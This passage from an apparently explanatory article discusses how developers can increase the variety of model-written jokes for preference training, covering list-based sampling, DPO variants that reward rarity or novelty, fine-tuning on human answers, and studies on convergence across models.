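Greater variety may lower quality somewhat in weaker models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the jokes, gave Llama's an average of 84.3 for single requests and 76.4 for lists with probabilities, while GPT-4.1's average fell by less than a point. More varied jokes aren't necessarily new. The varied set about drinking includes the old line about a whiskey diet on which the speaker has "lost three days already". The method draws out more of the jokes a model can already produce, which is useful to someone who wants ten of them, but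 it doesn't make the model better at writing jokes.

For a developer building preference pairs, asking for a list of jokes in one request is an easy way to get candidates that differ. If a model writes 24 jokes in separate requests and repeats itself as often as ChatGPT did in 2023, about 19 of the 276 possible pairs will contain the same joke twice. In those pairs a rater can only choose between two wordings, but DPO still trains the model on that choice as if it were about humour.

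Lists work less well for large collections. Mozo Quesada and colleagues point out that verbalised sampling has no memory from one request to the next, so the same jokes can turn up in hundreds of lists even when each list is varied. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to produce repeats in long runs.

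Banning the repeated items isn't enough. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead and more often made up names that no real person has. Keeping count of the names used worked better. Their program has the model write a story with blanks for the names and suggest several sets of names, each with a probability. The program then favours sets whose names have been rare so far. The strictest version cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. A developer could keep a similar count of punchlines, though recognising the same punchline in different words is harder than matching names.

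### Making DPO reward unusual answers

Developers can also change the pairs or the loss so that DPO itself favours variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes three such methods.

Diverse Preference Optimization selects pairs by rarity as well as quality. For example, a developer could have a model write 24 jokes about coffee and set a minimum quality score. The rarest joke above the minimum becomes the chosen answer, and a common joke below it becomes the rejected one. Training then moves the model away from stock jokes without rewarding nonsense, as long as the scores are reliable.

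The minimum score has to be high, because the rarest acceptable joke is usually not the best one. A model judge is also most likely to be wrong about rare answers, as with Lange's captions, so human ratings would be worth their cost for those answers.

Chung and colleagues, who also ran the *LiteraryTaste* study, keep the pairs but give more weight to those won by unusual answers. In principle, such weights could cancel typicality bias exactly. Suppose raters choose a stock joke over an equally funny new one four times out of five. If each win for the new joke counts four times as much in the loss, DPO learns that the jokes are equally good. But nobody knows the right weight for jokes in advance, and if a rater picks a strange, unfunny joke by mistake, that mistake also counts four times.

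Creative Preference Optimization adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the usual measure of quality. This fits the theory that a joke needs an unexpected turn, but a random string of words is also novel and surprising. A caption model trained by reinforcement learning still collapsed when Lange rewarded it for surprise and relevance. The risk is smaller when a model is trained on fixed preference pairs.

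A narrower method, Final Token Preference Optimization, trains a model to avoid particular overused words and phrases. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, it suppresses about 90% of them while reducing quality by less than 1%. It might stop a model from starting every joke with "Why did the", but the model could still tell the same joke in another form.

### When human writing restores variety

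Skobelev and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning has to narrow what a model writes. They take the rate at which two of a model's answers to a question match and divide it by the rate for two people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices.

They tested four small open models on three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on too little data could move a model away from the human level, and one model that started near it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering. On programming problems, where two of the models started out more varied than people, SFT also moved all four towards the human level.

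They also prove that the gap between the model's and people's matching rates can't exceed √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. So a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are. But this guarantee is weak for jokes. If two people's jokes match 1% of the time and the divergence is only 0.01, the bound allows the model's jokes to match 11% of the time. The divergence will usually be much larger than 0.01 for a model that writes whole jokes.

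This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because SFT and DPO have different targets. SFT trains a model to imitate the whole range of answers in its data, so more data brings the model closer to that range. DPO trains the model towards the answers that raters prefer. If raters favour familiar answers, more pairs bring the model closer to a narrow range of answers. Skobelev and colleagues accept that such effects persist however many pairs a developer collects.

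SFT on human jokes can therefore widen the range of a model's output if the jokes are varied, ideally with many for each prompt. The *New Yorker* contest, with thousands of captions per cartoon, comes close to the surveys in this respect, but a single comedian's jokes, like those used in *HumorGen*, do not.

Human-written jokes could also widen the range of what a model writes under DPO, depending on what they are paired with. If the chosen jokes come from hundreds of people and the rejected ones are the model's own stock jokes, training makes the scarecrow and atoms jokes less likely without favouring any one replacement. Likelihood displacement is still a risk with these pairs. If raters instead choose between two of the model's own jokes, they will often see the scarecrow joke, and anyone who hasn't heard it before may well pick it. Counting repeated jokes before and after training would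 be sensible.

### Different models, similar answers

Using several models to generate synthetic jokes adds less variety if the models tend to write similar things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they do. Its best-known example is a set of 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models, which it describes as forming two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this claim using answers from 43 open models, which the original researchers shared with them. Rivers were the clear favourite, appearing in 90.2% of the answers. The many other ideas were much rarer, and weaving, for example, appeared in only 3.3%. When they tested newer models on 12 subjects, answers about time were also among the least varied.

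Schaeffer and colleagues also question how the original study measured similarity. The study reports that more than 60% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, while unrelated answers score about 0.1. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary, which can raise the score even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Models do converge, but by less than the original comparison implies. People also reuse ideas, and have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study includes a set of human answers, so how models compare with people is unknown.

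A developer who adds a second model to write joke data therefore gets twice as many jokes but fewer than twice as many ideas. Personas, which *HumorGen* used, may add more ideas, but a developer shouldn't leave the choice to a model. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Generators* that simply asking a model for diverse personas usually gives a cluster of stereotypes. They got a wider range by spreading the personas along chosen dimensions, such as attitudes or preferences, and then having a model fill in the details.

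The long tail in the metaphor data suggests that models can produce unusual ideas, so rewording the request might bring out more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded prompts, including one with an instruction to avoid whatever most models would write. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and they could classify fewer of the answers.

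Jokes written by people would be the natural remedy for this repetition, but they are getting harder to buy. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three of the prompts, then discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A developer who commissions jokes in the same way may also receive model-written ones, including the scarecrow joke.
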